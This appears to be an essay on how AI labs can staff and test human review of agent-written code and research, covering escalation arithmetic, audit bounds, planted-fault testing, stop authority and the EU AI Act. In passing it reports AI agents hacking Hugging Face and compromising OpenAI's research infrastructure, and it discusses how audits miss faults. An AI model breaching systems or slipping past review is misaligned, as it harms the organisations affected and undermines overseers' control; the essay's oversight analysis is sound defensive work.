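The danger is that labs will trust agents on the other tasks too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how this could go wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. In its scenario, agents produce many convincing studies, some with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The lab combines the studies into an assessment that its next model is safe, and confidently releases a dangerous model.

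Investigating incidents can also depend on AI. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an inquiry into how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's AI credits to investigate. They warned that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation. The record of an agent's activity may be far too long for people to read, so investigators need AI to find the relevant parts, but they also need enough time and skill to check some of what the AI leaves out.

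### A staffing calculation

As an illustration, suppose a lab's agents produce 1,000 changes a week, and experts spend 30 minutes reviewing each one. The lab could instead send 200 difficult or important changes to experts, who spend 45 minutes on each, and accept the other 800 after automated checks. Experts would also audit a random 40 of those 800, spending 30 minutes on each.

| Arrangement | Changes experts read | Hours on escalated changes | Hours on other changes | Total hours |
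|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read all 1,000 changes | 1,000 | None | 500 | 500 |
| Experts read 200 escalated changes and audit 40 others | 240 | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| The same rules, with 3,000 changes | 720 | 450 | 60 | 510 |

Escalation cuts the experts' hours by about two-thirds. But if volume then triples, the lab needs slightly more expert hours than when experts read everything, and 88% of those hours go to hard cases. A lab that had dismissed its experts after introducing escalation would have to hire them back, and would need people who could handle hard cases nearly all day. Tripling is a modest assumption, given how quickly agent activity has grown at OpenAI and Anthropic.

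The audits can also miss many faults. If experts find no faults in 40 randomly chosen changes, the usual 95% upper bound on the true fault rate is roughly 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. Up to about 57 of the 760 changes that nobody read could be faulty. This assumes that the auditors catch every fault in the changes they read. If they catch only 40% of them, the bound rises to about 19%, or more than 140 of the unread changes.

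Auditing the same share of a larger volume doesn't reduce the possible number of faults. With 3,000 changes, 120 clean audits would lower the bound to 2.5%, but 2.5% of the 2,280 unread changes is still 57 possible faults. To lower the bound to 1% at the original volume, experts would have to spend 150 hours auditing 300 changes. The total would then be 300 hours a week, still 200 fewer than reading everything.

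How well oversight works depends heavily on which changes the lab escalates to human experts. An AI's confidence is a poor guide unless the lab has checked how often the AI is right when it is confident. Hospitals can check this against reference diagnoses, so it may make sense for them to have some scans read by only a radiologist or only the AI. A lab usually has no such reference for a research conclusion, so it should also escalate according to how much harm a mistake could do.

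Suppose an agent reorganises the data for training a new model and accidentally includes the questions from a safety test. The code runs, and the model's test score goes up. An expert should review a change like that, however confident the agent is, because people will use the score to decide whether the model is safe to release.

Work that other work depends on also deserves extra review time. OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company revised 14 manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. Spending a few more hours checking the first argument might have saved the work that relied on it.

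### Specialists and people who know the system

Escalated cases should go to people who know the relevant field. When the AI's advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. People judging questions outside their own fields did worse than they would have done by accepting every AI answer. Specialists may also be better at directing agents. Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction in coding sessions when the user has more domain expertise.

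A lab doesn't need a full-time specialist in every field. If 5% of the 200 escalated changes concern cryptography, a cryptographer could review them in seven and a half hours a week. The lab might share that person with another team or hire a contractor. But no published experiment seems to have compared specialists with generalists at finding faults in agent-written work at a leading lab, so it is unclear how many more faults a specialist would catch.

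An outside cryptographer also wouldn't know which of the lab's systems rely on the code. In the training-data example, an experienced machine-learning researcher could read the change carefully and still miss the problem if nobody had told them which datasets the lab keeps for testing. Firms already give most reviews to people who know the code under review, although nobody has shown how much this improves detection.

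Labs may be making knowledge of how their systems work harder to pass on. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen as researchers ask agents for help instead, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Asking agents probably saves everyone time, but a researcher who asks a colleague about a broken experiment may also learn how the system works and whom to ask next time. A lab could replace some of that learning by pairing a new reviewer with someone who has worked on the system for years.

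Some conclusions may be worth assigning to two experts. Giving each of the 200 escalated changes to two reviewers would raise the total from 170 hours to 320. In *TASTE*, the combination of discussion and filtering for strong confidence brought researchers' judgements closer to those of colleagues who had discussed the same proposals separately. This is better evidence than agreement between two people who have talked to each other. But people who agree can still be wrong, and in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, discussion made non-experts more confident without making them more accurate. A lab could try using two experts on research proposals, where misreadings and differences of opinion seem common, before paying for two on every difficult code change.

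Lab staff may underestimate how much they need their colleagues. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to its most advanced agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A smaller team could produce more with agents, but it would have fewer people who know its systems and can tell when an agent is wrong.

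### Practice without AI

Reviewers could also spend part of each week working without AI. The lab that needs 170 hours of reviewing a week would employ nine reviewers at 20 hours each. If each also spent one eight-hour day a week writing code or analysing data by hand, that would add 72 hours, for a total of 242. This is still less than half the time the lab originally spent reading everything.

The case for a practice day without AI is strongest for junior staff. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had an AI assistant learned less about a new library than those who didn't. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is much weaker, so they may need less practice. Nobody has tested whether working unaided makes reviewers better at finding faults in an agent's work. A lab could test this cheaply by randomly assigning some reviewers to the practice day and comparing how many planted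 faults each group catches.

Practice should cover the work that reviewers have to judge. Spending a day finding out why an experiment gave an implausible result could teach someone to recognise the mistakes that cause such results, whereas memorising Python's syntax would probably waste the day. If the lab no longer needs juniors to write routine code, the practice day would also give them a way to learn.

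### Planting faults to test reviewers

Planting faults in the work reviewers check is the most direct way to find out whether they are doing their job. Researchers have done this with radiologists and with experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts checking the video ratings caught fewer than half of the planted faults. The method can therefore measure how well reviewers catch faults, but labs don't appear to have published results from using it routinely on agents' code or research.

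The lab would need to plant many faults to measure reviewers' detection rate precisely. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, their true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. Planting all the faults in one week would also make faults unusually common, and people tend to catch a larger share of faults when they are common.

If the lab planted ten faults a week among the 240 changes that experts already read, planted faults would make up about 4% of what they review. The extra reading would take at most seven and a half hours a week, and the lab would have 100 results after ten weeks. By then it might have switched to a new agent whose mistakes look different, so it would have to keep updating the faults. Old faults that reviewers missed and somebody discovered later would be a good source of new ones to plant. The lab would also need a reliable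 way to remove every planted fault before the code goes live.

The lab should send the results to the people who decide staffing as well as to the reviewers. If reviewers miss faults they recognise as soon as someone points them out, the lab should look at their workload and attention. If they still can't see what is wrong after an explanation, the lab should train them or bring in someone who knows the subject.

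### Authority to stop work

A reviewer who finds a serious fault can prevent harm only if the lab lets them stop the work or someone more senior acts quickly. Passi and Singh recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop the work. This is sensible, but there seems to be no experiment comparing reviewers who have that authority with reviewers who don't.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much work stopping can disrupt. On 20 July, the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

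In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the fall. Stopping one project therefore left little hardware idle, which should make managers less reluctant to do it. However, stopping a project may not reduce reviewers' workload, because the replacement work needs checking too.

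These were company decisions, so they don't show whether an individual reviewer at OpenAI could have stopped a run. A lab could let any reviewer pause a change or an experiment for a day and require a senior person who isn't responsible for the project's deadline to decide what happens next. It could then record how often the pauses were justified, to discourage needless pauses without making reviewers afraid to stop anything.

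### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, and some AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 binds providers, the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed and put them on the market under their own name. They must design each system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

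Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the online shop bought an AI system to rank job applicants, the seller would have to make it possible to oversee the system, and the shop would have to find someone able to oversee it.

The Act's rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed amendments that postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

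Neither article sets a minimum qualification or detection rate. No single qualification would suit every system, but without a minimum standard an employer could comply on paper with a short course that leaves overseers unable to recognise a bad decision. Testing whether overseers catch planted faults would give the employer, and a regulator, better evidence of competence than a certificate.

The rules also leave out much of the work that labs now give to agents. Writing a lab's research code isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the competence rules generally won't apply to the people who review that code. The rules would apply if the lab used AI to choose which reviewers to hire.
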